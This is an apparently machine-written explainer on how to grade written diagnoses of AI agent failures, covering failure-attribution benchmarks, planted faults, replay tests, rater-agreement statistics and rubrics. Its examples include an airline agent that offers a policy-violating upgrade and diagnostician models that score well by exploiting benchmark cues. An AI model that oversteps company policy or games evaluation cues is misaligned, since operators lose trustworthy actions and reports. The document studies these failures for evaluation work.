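# Judging whether a written diagnosis of an AI failure is correct

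## What a written diagnosis claims and what a grader must decide

In work on AI systems, a diagnosis is a written explanation of why a system failed or misbehaved in a given case. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps and call tools such as a document search or a payment system. An agent's trajectory is the record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators spent 62.5 hours going through 170 failed runs by hand, at 20 to 24 minutes a run. Because this takes so long, developers often ask another model to write the explanation. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) observes that people now rely on such explanations to understand their agents, but often do not measure whether the explanations are sound.

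Judging a diagnosis involves three roles. The agent is the system that failed, the diagnostician is the person or model that writes the explanation, and the grader is the person or model that decides whether the explanation is correct. Papers name these roles inconsistently, and "judge" can mean either of the last two. In Pisupati and colleagues' study, the judges are diagnosticians, models that flag an agent's errors and explain them, and human annotators do the grading. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the judge is the grader, a model that compares an explanation with ones that experts wrote.

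### A refund of the wrong amount

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle complaints, with instructions to apply whatever compensation policy is in force. A run goes like this:

1. The agent reads a message from a customer whose order came late.
2. It opens the order record and notes, correctly, that the order cost $80 and came nine days late.
3. It searches the company's documents for the compensation policy. The results list one from 2024 and one from 2026 that replaced it.
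4. It opens the 2024 policy, where the compensation for any late order is 10 percent of the price.
5. It works out 10 percent of $80.
6. It refunds $8.
7. It tells the customer that the matter is settled.

The agent never opens the 2026 policy, which grants 20 percent compensation for any late order. Under that policy, the customer should have received $16. The case is invented but plausible. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests agents in a simulated retailer's back office that holds both the current compensation policy and an outdated one.

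Four diagnosticians might explain the failure as follows.

- The correct diagnosis: "At step 4 the agent opened the 2024 compensation policy, which was no longer in force, and it never opened the 2026 policy listed beside it. It therefore applied a rate of 10 percent instead of 20 and refunded $8 instead of $16. Opening the 2026 policy before working out the refund would have prevented this."
- The misreading diagnosis, with the right step and the wrong reason: "At step 4 the agent opened the right compensation policy but misread it, taking the rate to be 10 percent when the document gives 20. It therefore refunded $8 instead of $16. Reading the document again before working out the refund would have prevented this."
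- The vague diagnosis: "The agent did not check its information carefully enough before it acted, and this led to a wrong result. It should verify key facts before taking important actions."
- The delivery-date diagnosis, fluent but false: "At step 2 the agent mistook the dispatch date for the delivery date, so the order appeared to be only two days late. Orders less than a week late fall into the lower compensation band, at 10 percent, and the customer accordingly received $8, exactly half of the $16 due. Comparing the two dates in the order record would have prevented this."

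Almost nothing in the delivery-date diagnosis is true except the amounts. The agent had the correct delay at step 2, and neither policy has bands. But the diagnosis is specific and its arithmetic works, so a hurried reader could easily prefer it to the correct one.

### Four claims in one paragraph

A full diagnosis contains four separate claims. The first is about which step was decisive, meaning where the run went wrong. Barke and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, but other studies define it differently. The second claim is about what kind of error it was. Barke and colleagues sort errors into nine categories. Under their scheme, the refund error is probably a failure to follow instructions, since the agent had been told to use the policy in force. The misreading diagnosis would classify the same step as misinterpretation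 of a tool's output.

A diagnosis also claims that a chain of events led from the error to the failure. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) takes its account of this chain from software engineering, where a fault causes a visible failure only if the program executes it, it produces an incorrect state, and that state reaches the output. Similarly, the 2024 policy in the folder causes a failure only if the agent opens it, uses its 10 percent figure in the calculation and pays out the result. The paper also says an explanation should identify what would have to change for the failure to disappear, which is the last claim a diagnosis makes.

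| Diagnosis | Where | What kind | Chain | Preventive change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | right | right | right | right |
| Misreading | right | wrong | wrong at its first link | would not have helped |
| Vague | missing | too broad to check | missing | too general to act on |
| Delivery-date | wrong | wrong | wrong, though it ends at the right amount | would not have helped |

Diagnoses often identify where a fault is but get its kind wrong. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 375 cases from systems made of many small cooperating programs, called services. Each case had one fault planted on purpose, so the right answer was known. A model had to name the faulty service and say which of five kinds of fault it had. With only the raw data and a programming tool, the model ranked the right service first in 85.4% of cases but named the right kind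 of fault in only 41.4%, where guessing would give 20%. In 46.2% of its runs, it had the right service and the wrong kind. The model tended to name a fault after its most prominent symptom, so it mostly labelled memory and disk faults as processor faults.

Finding the decisive step can also be easier than naming the failure's category. On short runs from a cloud-incident system, with a median of three steps, Barke and colleagues' best settings found the decisive step in 82.5% of cases and the category in 65.9%. On runs of a web-and-file assistant, with a median of 33 steps, the figures were 36.4% and 46.2%. Some of this difference arises because longer runs have more steps to choose from, so a score for locating the step means little without the length of the runs.

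A diagnosis can also locate an error correctly but explain it badly. Pisupati and colleagues had experienced data scientists grade 1,131 error flags that models had raised in customer-support and coding runs. The annotators marked 555 as "spot on", 289 as correctly placed but poorly reasoned, and the remaining 287 as flags that should not have been raised. So about a third of the correctly placed flags came with a wrong or inadequate reason, much like the misreading diagnosis. The scheme has no label for good reasoning about the wrong place, because such reasoning explains an error that does not exist. In Porbeck and colleagues' user study, 12 participants graded 24 explanations of software bugs. They passed 91% on identifying the problem and 78% on the causal chain. All 12 agreed on the problem grade for ten explanations, but on the causal chain grade for only four.

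### Why prose is harder to grade than a step number

When the answer is a step number, a one-line program can grade it. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), for example, counts a prediction as correct when it equals the labelled step. The misreading diagnosis gets full marks under this rule, so somebody has to grade the prose to catch its mistake.

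A correct diagnosis can be worded in many ways. "It paid out under superseded rules without looking at the new ones" describes the refund error fairly but shares almost no phrases with the correct diagnosis above, while the misreading diagnosis shares whole clauses with it. A grader that counted matching words would therefore rank the false account over the true one, which is why Porbeck and colleagues call similarity to a reference text a weak proxy for the quality of an explanation. *BenchTrace* (2026) instructs its model grader to decide whether two diagnoses describe the same underlying failure, ignore minor differences in wording, and give zero to any diagnosis too vague to be informative. These instructions are sensible, but the grader must still judge what counts as the same underlying failure.

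A failure may also have several real causes. The shop left an outdated policy where the agent would find it, the agent did not compare the dates of the two documents, and it paid the refund without checking again. Changing any one of these might have prevented the error. In and colleagues gave 289 runs to three screened experts, who marked every step they thought had induced the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one of their illustrations, two analysts blame different steps because one expects the agents to search the web first and the other finds it acceptable to write code first.

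In and colleagues conclude that several attributions can be valid at once. Disagreement alone does not quite prove this, since some of the marks made by only one expert may reflect oversights, and the experts had no common rule for choosing among causes. Either way, a grader who has only one expert's answer will reject diagnoses that another expert would defend. Canale and Soulis criticize benchmarks built on a single labelled step for the same reason.

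A plausible explanation can also make a grader more likely to accept a wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to accept or reject answers to questions about images, with and without an explanation. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers shown alone and 29.7% of the same answers shown with an ordinary justification. Text written to persuade was no more effective than the ordinary justification. The models also rejected fewer correct answers when given an explanation, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so the explanations mainly lowered the models' threshold for accepting an answer. Two of the 14 models rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was attached.

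These were answers about images, so applying this to diagnoses is an inference. If anything, a grader of diagnoses has a harder job, because someone checking an answer about an image can hide the explanation and judge the answer alone, but in a diagnosis the explanation is what must be graded.

Giving a grader the right answer doesn't always help either. *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave four model graders 142 medical outputs that physicians had scored as failures, along with the correct diagnosis for each. The strictest grader still passed 47.9% of them, and one passed every output for which it returned a valid score. All four graders were small or older models, so these rates may not be typical of current graders.

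### Three ways of judging

A grader can compare the diagnosis with a known answer, inspect the evidence in the trajectory, or test the diagnosis by experiment.

Comparison is the quickest method, and it works as long as the known answer is right and complete. But a match doesn't show whether the diagnostician investigated the failure or guessed. A diagnostician who has seen many refund failures might write "outdated policy" without opening either document, and the answer would match. *DataTrace* (2026) calls a correct cause reached without proper investigation a "lucky guess". *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes investigations in which a model identifies both the faulty component and the root cause but scores zero for the evidence it collected. In one, the model correctly reports a mismatch between a network service and the labels of the programs behind it without ever looking up the labels.

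A grader can inspect the evidence without a reference answer. In the refund run, step 2 contains the words "nine days late", which is enough to reject the delivery-date diagnosis. But the trajectory doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The agent might have opened the 2026 policy and misapplied that as well.

Testing the preventive change takes an experiment. In a procedure called replay, Canale and Soulis restore the run to the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue. This tests the preventive change directly, but the other claims only indirectly. Opening the 2026 policy at step 5 would probably correct the refund just as well as opening it at step 4, and Canale and Soulis accept that an effective repair need not be at the earliest cause. They also discard any written reason before the run continues, so a diagnostician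 with a good repair and a false explanation would score well.

### Agreement between graders

Since so much rests on judgement, studies usually report how often two graders agree. The plain percentage, raw agreement, can flatter them. Take two graders who each read the same 100 diagnoses:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
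| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of the 100. But both accept nearly everything, and two people who did that without reading a word would agree most of the time too. If A accepted 88% at random and B accepted 87% at random, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of the diagnoses and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%, for a chance agreement of about 78.1%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually fill:

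kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low here because both graders rejected only five of the 20 diagnoses that at least one of them rejected. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If both graders had accepted 43 diagnoses, both had rejected 42, and they had still disagreed on 15, raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70.

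With more categories, chance agreement usually shrinks and kappa moves closer to raw agreement. Two raters in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) sorted 30 failures into seven kinds of root cause and agreed on 29, for a kappa of 0.957. With so few cases, one more disagreement would have lowered it to roughly 0.91. Barke and colleagues had three annotators. Kappa is defined for two, so they computed it for each pair and report a mean of 0.89. They class anything from 0.8 up as near perfect.

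Kappa measures consistency and nothing more. If both graders fall for the delivery-date diagnosis, that counts as an agreement like any other.

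## Fixing the correct answer: which cause counts, and who says so

Checking a diagnosis against a correct answer requires a definition of the cause, because "the step that caused the failure" can mean several things. It also requires a source for the answer, such as a team of annotators, a vote among models, an experiment, or a researcher who planted the fault.

A correct reference answer also requires a real failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that five public benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents were operating websites and desktop software. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task and the automatic checker had wrongly rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. For example, one task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The sample is small,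 and the 95% interval for the combined rate runs from about 10% to 22%. Any diagnosis or reference answer that blames the agent for one of these runs is false.

### Rival definitions of the cause

Many benchmarks take their definition from Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, with a responsible agent, a decisive step and a short explanation for each. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, write the definition out formally. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at step t with a feasible correct one, and let the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the cause:

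decisive step = min { t : correcting step t turns the failure into a success }

The definition of the decisive step in Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), *TrajAudit*, requires only that some alternative to the step would have led to success. Taken literally, that includes steps with nothing wrong with them. In the refund run, the agent could have searched only for the current policy at step 3 and never seen the 2024 document. Step 3 would therefore count as decisive, even though the agent's search was not a mistake. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, avoid this by telling annotators to choose a step only if it contains an explicit mistake, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation.

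But Qi and colleagues' definition also lets the rest of the run "unfold correctly" after the correction, whereas Jin and colleagues' definition requires the agent to succeed on its own. Suppose that, with step 4 corrected, the agent would have opened the 2026 policy and then misapplied it. Step 4 would be decisive under Qi and colleagues' definition but not under Jin and colleagues'.

Other definitions move the answer much further. An airline run that Qi and colleagues analyse shows how far. A customer asks an agent to change two flights and, with $200 to spend, to look into business class. Company policy requires the same cabin on every flight in a booking. The run has 49 steps, and these are the ones that matter:

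- Step 9: the agent searches for flights without applying the customer's time window, but finds a suitable one anyway.
- Step 25: upgrading both flights would cost too much, so the agent offers to upgrade only the outbound one, against the policy.
- Step 27: the agent submits the upgrade. The system prices both flights as business class, and the customer's gift card cannot cover the $725.
- Step 31: the agent submits the same request with another gift card, and it fails again.
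- Step 45: after more attempts to pay, the agent transfers the customer to a human.

| Definition of the cause | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First error of any kind | 9 | The search ignored the time window |
| Earliest decisive error | 25 | Without the forbidden offer, the payment failures would not have followed |
| First failure the agent never recovers from | 25 | The agent never withdraws the offer |
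| Missed chance to recover | 31 | The failure at step 27 was a warning, and the agent repeated the request |
| Action that puts the goal out of reach | probably none | The upgrade requests all failed, so the booking could still be put right |
| Point where the agent gave up | 45 | The agent handed the customer over |

The annotators chose step 25, which is the useful answer for a developer who wants to stop the agent from making such offers. A developer building a safeguard against repeated failed payments would care more about step 31. Step 9 is not much help to anyone.

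First errors generally make poor reference answers because agents repair so many of them. Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381 errors in 50 failed runs. Excluding the one critical error in each run, 61.9% of the errors were later repaired by the agents, and 6.6% went unrepaired but never affected anything.

Step 25 appears twice in the table, but the two definitions behind it can pick different steps. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure that the agents don't recover from. They describe a Who&When run whose official label marks a failed attempt by a web-browsing agent. The coordinating agent recovered by switching to an agent that reads files. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the coordinator relied on a file path it had made up. Someone who blamed the invented path would be right by Barke and colleagues' benchmark but wrong by Who&When's.

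### How far annotators agree

Published figures for how often annotators agree about failed runs range from near perfect to barely better than chance, and much of the variation comes from differences in what they had to judge. Some of these studies use Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to three or more annotators.

| Study | Who judged | What they judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | three people | whether a step contains any error | 0.538 |
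| Qi and colleagues | three people | whether the agent repaired an error, and whether it mattered | 0.378 |
| Qi and colleagues | three people | the decisive step, customer service | 0.91 |
| Qi and colleagues | three people | the decisive step, coding | 0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | two people | the decisive step, coding | 0.78 |
| Dong and colleagues | two models | whether the recorded failure was real | 0.71 |
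| Dong and colleagues | two models | the kind of cause | 0.41 |
| Dong and colleagues | two groups of people | probably whether the failure was real | 0.59 |
| Dong and colleagues | people against models | probably whether the failure was real | 0.19 to 0.32 |

People agreed better on the decisive step than on whether a step contains an error at all, but the two figures come from different runs and different procedures. When choosing the decisive step, annotators saw the benchmark's own account of what had gone wrong and suggested answers from three models, and both could have made them more likely to agree. They did not simply copy the suggestions, since those from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the final label in 76.8% of customer-service runs but only 31.4% of coding runs.

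The 0.67 for coding also leaves out the hardest cases, because Qi and colleagues dropped the 24 of 110 coding runs in which no two annotators had picked the same step. Agreement on what kind of thing each decisive error contradicted, such as the task's instructions or an earlier observation, was only 0.41 for customer service and 0.38 for coding.

Wang and colleagues also selected their runs before labelling them. They started with 500 candidates and removed those with ambiguous tasks, then those whose tests checked unstated requirements, and finally every run that failed more than one test, because several failed tests may have several causes. This left 102 runs. The exclusions are sensible for a benchmark that needs one answer per run, but they mean that the kappa of 0.78 was measured on unusually clear failures. Their guideline also settles a common dispute by counting a step as an error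 only when the agent has committed to a wrong direction, not when it is still exploring a wrong hypothesis.

A plausible explanation for the drop from 0.71 to 0.41 in Dong and colleagues' audit is that failures in different categories can look the same on screen. In one run, an agent clicked a button 27 times while the page kept showing no results. Under their rules, such repetition is a planning failure if the agent has no alternative strategy, and a feedback failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that the click did nothing.

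Dong and colleagues do not state which judgement the figures for people in that audit measure, but it is probably whether the failure was real. A raw agreement of 85.6% and a kappa of 0.59 imply a chance agreement of about 65%. That can happen only when one answer dominates, as "genuine failure" does here, whereas the causes fall into nine or more categories. The figures come from 104 runs chosen to include all 74 on which the two models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. This selection lowers the agreement between people and models, so 0.19 to 0.32 is not an estimate for ordinary runs.

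Models can also do the first round of labelling. Jin and colleagues had three models name the decisive step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All the usable answers agreed in 766 runs (51%), and two out of three agreed in 346 (23%). The remaining 384 (26%) had no majority and went to people. This is a good way to find the difficult runs, but it is weaker evidence that the other 1,112 labels are right, because three models can share a mistake and people settled only the runs without a majority.

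### Replay, and the rule that always blames the last step

An experiment can settle some disputes between annotators. Wang and colleagues picked 30 of their labelled runs at random, wrote a corrected version of the blamed step without looking at the known solution, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. As they acknowledge, this does not show that the blamed step was the only cause.

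Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, apply a stricter test, and few failures meet it. Their agents serve simulated airline and retail customers in a test environment called τ-bench, where success depends only on the final state of a database. The procedure has three parts:

1. Carry out the known correct actions on a fresh copy of the database, and record the result as the target.
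2. After each change that the agent made in the failed run, check whether the correct actions would still lead to the target.
3. Label the first change after which they no longer do.

They call this replay, although the agent never runs again. The test shows whether the goal could still be reached, but not whether this agent would have reached it.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In the others, which the paper calls omissions, the agent stopped while the goal was still reachable. In one four-step omission, the agent reasons, looks up the customer, reasons again, and transfers the customer to a human without making the requested change.

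Much of the contrast with 30 successes out of 30 comes from the definitions. Correcting the transfer might well have made that four-step run succeed, so the run could have a decisive error in the Who&When sense, but nothing in it made the goal impossible to reach. The share also depends heavily on the setting. With the same agent, it was 36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail tasks. With GPT-4.1 on a newer set of telecom tasks, it was 87.4%.

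A benchmark with one answer per run still needs a label for an omission. Naagarajan and Streif label the point where the agent gave up, meaning the transfer to a human or, if there was none, the last tool call. This definition puts the label at or near the end of the run, so a rule that always blames the last step, without reading anything, is right in 67%, 88% and 96% of failures on three sets of runs made up mostly of omissions. On two other sets, where more of the failures involved harmful changes, the rule is right in 15% and 41%.

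Some of the rule's success is trivial, because 14 of the 34 failed runs in the 88% set consist of a single action. But none of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif tested matched the rule on the three omission-heavy sets. When they kept only failures with a step that replay could confirm, the best rule based on position fell to near chance. (The 596 failures come from a separate batch of runs. On the five sets that they used to score the methods, 39 of 257 failures had a confirmed step.)

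One of Naagarajan and Streif's results depends more on the definition of the decisive step than on their method. A mid-sized open model named the labelled step in 41% of failures on one airline set and 5% on another. After they told it that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose to 85% and 31%. Before that, it had presumably been choosing an earlier cause, as most people would.

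To show how much a method adds, they subtract the score of the best rule that ignores the content:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Here Acc(f) is the share of runs in which method f names the labelled step, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best rule based on position alone. For a run of n steps numbered from zero, one candidate rule always chooses step 0, another the middle step, and another step n − 1. The score of a random guess is also computed, as the average of 1/n over the runs. The best positional rule is picked on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half, over many splits, so that it gains nothing from being chosen on its own test data. A method gets credit only if L is significantly above zero after correcting for the number of comparisons.

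On the airline set, always blaming the last step scores 0.88, so a method with an accuracy of 0.53 has a gain of −0.35. On the part of Who&When with agent teams assembled by an algorithm, always blaming the first step scores 0.159. The best published result there is 0.516, a gain of about 0.36, while another published result, 0.125, is lower than the score from always blaming the first step. So some methods clearly do more than exploit position, but this is hard to see from raw accuracy.

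Naagarajan and Streif also report a version that, like kappa, divides by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, but they warn that it becomes unstable when the baseline rule is nearly perfect. Where blaming the last step is right 96% of the time, a method can improve on that rule by at most four percentage points, and a few disputed labels could determine whether it does.

### Planted faults and the traces they leave

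When researchers plant a fault, they know the cause without having to search for it. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, uses this method. Jin and colleagues report that each of its 12,326 failed runs began as a success. Its makers inserted one error into each run and kept the run only if it then failed, so the experiment also supports the label. Other researchers plant tendencies in whole models, so a diagnosis has to identify the tendency rather than a numbered step.

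Inserting an error can leave traces, though, and a diagnostician may find those traces instead of the error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) propose four tests of whether a high score required checking the faulty step against the rest of the run.

The input restriction test hides most of the run and checks whether the label is still predictable. A simple word classifier was trained to score each step from its own text, without seeing the task or any other step. On runs from ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text-based game, it found the planted error in all 311 cases. On smolagents, which supplies about half of the text runs in Who&When Pro, it found the error in 95.2% of 3,276 cases. GPT-4.1, an older model, found 58.8% of the planted errors in ALFAgent when it read whole runs. The classifier relied mostly on ordinary words, such as "already", "so" and "now".

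The faulty step in an ALFAgent run can also usually be found without reading the log's text. The error was inserted by adding an instruction at one step, and the log contains no reasoning after that step. Choosing the last step with any reasoning gives the correct answer in 310 of the 311 runs.

These results do not quite prove that the classifier found traces of the insertion. In one ALFAgent error, the agent decides to use a CD instead of a cellphone, and a careful reader might catch that from this step alone. Xu and Gao cannot separate errors that are obvious on their own from errors that the insertion made noticeable. Either way, a high score on these runs is not evidence that a diagnostician compared steps.

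Diagnosticians may not use a cue even when one exists, so Xu and Gao test for this by moving the cue and leaving the error where it is. They call this test cue following. In the ALFAgent runs, they filled the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible text about the task. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, and none of the 361 correct answers the two had given at the old boundary moved to the new one.

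Models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels behaved very differently. Before the change, two small open models scored between 99.7% and 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. After it, the smaller model's score fell by 97.7 and 99.0 points in two training runs, and the larger model's fell by 35.7 and 30.9. The extra text may itself have made the task harder, but the word classifier, which has no information about where the reasoning stops, lost only 9 points. At most 8.4% of the fine-tuned models' answers moved to the new boundary. These models had come to depend on the cue, and without it they mostly chose some other step after the error.

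This affects how to read other results from trained diagnosticians. Jin and colleagues' own method scores 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from that benchmark. It scores 33.3% on Who&When runs from a hand-built system after training on their own collection of natural failures. The Who&When runs are far longer, which could account for much of the gap. But the simple word classifier scores 95.2% on the smolagents runs that make up about half of the planted set, so cues are a plausible explanation for the rest.

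Overall accuracy can also hide what a diagnostician adds to a simple rule. Residual accuracy, the third of the tests, is the diagnostician's score on only the runs that the rule gets wrong. Xu and Gao apply it to AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted errors with natural failures. GPT-4.1 and a word classifier that sees one turn at a time had the same overall accuracy, each getting 82 of 163 failures right, but only 36 of those were the same failures. GPT-4.1 got 46 of the classifier's 81 misses right, a residual accuracy of 56.8%, and got 46 wrong that the classifier got right.

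What produces this tie is the mix of cases, which is the subject of the last test, aggregation:

| AFTraj failures | Word classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

If the set had contained only natural failures, GPT-4.1 would have led by 34.5 points. Planting may not account for all of that, since every coding failure in the set is planted and most of the natural failures come from other kinds of task. Jin and colleagues report that models also proposed and checked the labels for the natural failures, so part of GPT-4.1's lead may come from models agreeing with each other.

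The scoring formula can have the same effect as the mix. In the Aegis benchmark, the task is to name all the faulty agents in a conversation. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scores 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scores 50.0%. Xu and Gao found that when only a completely correct list counts, blaming every agent scores 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 20.7%.

### Choosing a source and accepting several answers

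Wherever the correct answer comes from, annotators, diagnosticians and graders should all use the same written definition of which cause counts. Otherwise a grader will mark down a diagnostician for answering a different question, as happened to the model whose accuracy went from 41% to 85%.

Planted faults suit tests that need many cases and a correct answer that is known for certain. Test results on planted faults should be reported with a word classifier's score and separate results for natural failures. Planted faults are risky as training data, for the reasons seen in the fine-tuned models. People still have to do much of the labelling for natural failures, and their agreement is more informative if it includes the runs that the researchers later dropped.

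Where the situation can be restored, replaying a sample of the failures with the labelled step corrected is a worthwhile check on the labels. Even 30 runs are informative, because if the correction did not help in 10% of cases, all 30 would succeed only about 4% of the time.

A single reference answer is often a convention. Because the usual definition of the decisive step includes the word "earliest", a run can have at most one, however many real causes it has. In Qi and colleagues' 50 runs, 104 errors besides the labelled ones persisted to the end, about two per run, though some were probably consequences of the labelled error. On TRAIL, a benchmark that records every error, Naagarajan and Streif count more than one error in 81.1% of runs.

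Accepting more than one answer is justified when annotators who use the same definition of the cause still disagree and can each cite evidence, or when replaying the run shows that correcting either of two steps makes it succeed. If annotators disagree because they use different definitions, the remedy is to choose one. Each accepted answer also needs its own explanation. Otherwise, a diagnosis could pass by combining the step from one answer with the reason from another, even though no annotator would defend that combination.

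Some runs have two independent errors, each enough to fail the task. Correcting only one does not prevent the failure, so under Jin and colleagues' definition neither step is decisive and the run has no correct answer. Wang and colleagues avoid most such cases by keeping only runs with a single failed test. A benchmark that includes such runs should require a diagnosis to name both errors, since a developer who fixed only one would see the agent fail again.

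Accepting any step close to the labelled one is a poor substitute for a list of valid answers. Barke and colleagues report exact accuracy and accuracy within one, three and five steps of the label. Their cloud-incident runs have between two and six steps, so a tolerance of five accepts every step, which is why the reported accuracy is 100%. In the refund run, a tolerance of two would accept the delivery-date diagnosis, even though the error it places at step 2 never happened.

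A longer list of accepted answers also makes guessing easier. If both step 4 and step 5 count as correct in the seven-step refund run, a random guess is right two times in seven instead of one time in seven. The content-blind rules also have to be rescored against the longer list.

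## Writing a marking scheme for diagnoses

A reference answer gives the cause of a failure, but a grader also needs to know how much of that cause a diagnosis must identify and which mistakes should make it fail. A rubric settles both in advance by listing what a diagnosis must claim, and must not claim, to earn each mark.

Most of the evidence on marking free text by machine comes from schools and universities, where the work began in the 1960s. Essay scoring measures the quality of the writing, while short-answer grading checks whether a few sentences have the right content. A diagnosis is closer to a short answer, because naming the true cause should count for more than writing well.

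### Near misses and bad misses

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2 marks, though, a gap of two marks is worse than a gap of one. Most research on school marking therefore uses quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *S-GRADES*, define as

QWK = 1 − (Σ w_ij O_ij) / (Σ w_ij E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

O_ij is the number of texts that got mark i from one grader and mark j from the other. E_ij is the number expected by chance, and k is the number of possible marks. Suppose a person and a model each mark 20 diagnoses:

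| | Model gives 0 | Model gives 1 | Model gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person gives 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Person gives 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Person gives 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |

With three possible marks, a one-mark gap has a weight of 0.25 and a two-mark gap has a weight of 1. There are six one-mark gaps, with a total weight of 1.5. Chance alone would produce 9.6 one-mark gaps and 3.6 two-mark gaps, with a total weight of 6.0. QWK is therefore 1 − 1.5/6.0 = 0.75.

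A second model could have the same totals but disagree with the person on only four diagnoses, two by one mark and two by two marks. Raw agreement would rise from 70% to 80%, and ordinary kappa from 0.55 to 0.70. But QWK would fall to 1 − 2.5/6.0 = 0.58, because the second model gave full marks to one diagnosis that the person thought worthless, and no marks to another that the person gave full marks.

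When there are only two possible marks, QWK and ordinary kappa give the same value. QWK makes no sense for labels without an order, such as kinds of error.

### Ten questions that many studies share

Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 QWK figures from eight studies, all of which used schoolchildren's answers to the same ten science and reading questions. Each figure measures how closely one model's marks, in one configuration, matched human marks on one question. Hardy's regression allowed for differences between questions, studies, models and training methods, so that hundreds of figures from one study would not count as hundreds of independent results.

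Hardy gives no overall average. The studies' median QWKs range from 0.45 to 0.76, and their average is about 0.60 when weighted by the number of QWK figures in each study. This average is a poor guide to current models, because 360 of the figures come from the lowest-scoring study, which prompted models from GPT-4o's generation and earlier. Many of the others come from small models trained on marked answers.

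Models agreed with people less on reading questions than on science questions. Agreement was worst on a question that asked for one character trait of a girl in a story, with a supporting detail. Human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly on it, at 0.968, while the best model's agreement with them was 0.734 and GPT-4's was 0.495. Models often gave credit for "frustrated" or "helping", which describe a passing emotion or an action, not a trait. In Hardy's informal trials, giving models more detailed instructions, the full story and prompts to reason first made little difference.

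A grader of diagnoses constantly has to distinguish between different errors that lead to similar results. For example, an agent may end up with the wrong rate because it opened an outdated policy or because it misread a current one.

Hardy also found no link between how well people agreed on a question and how well models marked it. Ten questions are too few to rule out a link, but the result is a good reason to test a model on every item of a rubric, including the ones that people find easy.

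Wording can affect a mark even when the meaning stays the same. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) altered pupils' science answers in several ways and found that swapping in synonyms hurt the marking more than any other change, including typing errors. Some of the swaps had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the model was not always at fault. When Hardy changed one word in a prompt to describe the pupil as Black instead of White, ChatGPT's mark for the same story fell from 1 to 0. Hardy ran each version only once, in 2024, so the drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

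Published results probably overstate how well the models perform. Hardy found 75 studies that tried language models on these questions, and 65 of them either did not report QWK or left out some of the questions. Hardy suspects that researchers were leaving out bad results.

### Repeatable marks and correct marks

In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) separates a grading system's agreement with an expert from its consistency across runs, and points out that a system that is only consistent will repeat its own mistakes.

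Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, measured both how consistent LLM marks were and how well they agreed with official labels. GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen each marked 996 answers three times, giving 0 to 4 on each of five criteria. The answers came from SciEntsBank, a collection of pupils' science answers with official labels. For marks averaged over the three runs, the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between answers, was between 0.977 and 0.992. But when an average of 3 or more counted as a pass, kappa with the official labels was only 0.49 to 0.59.

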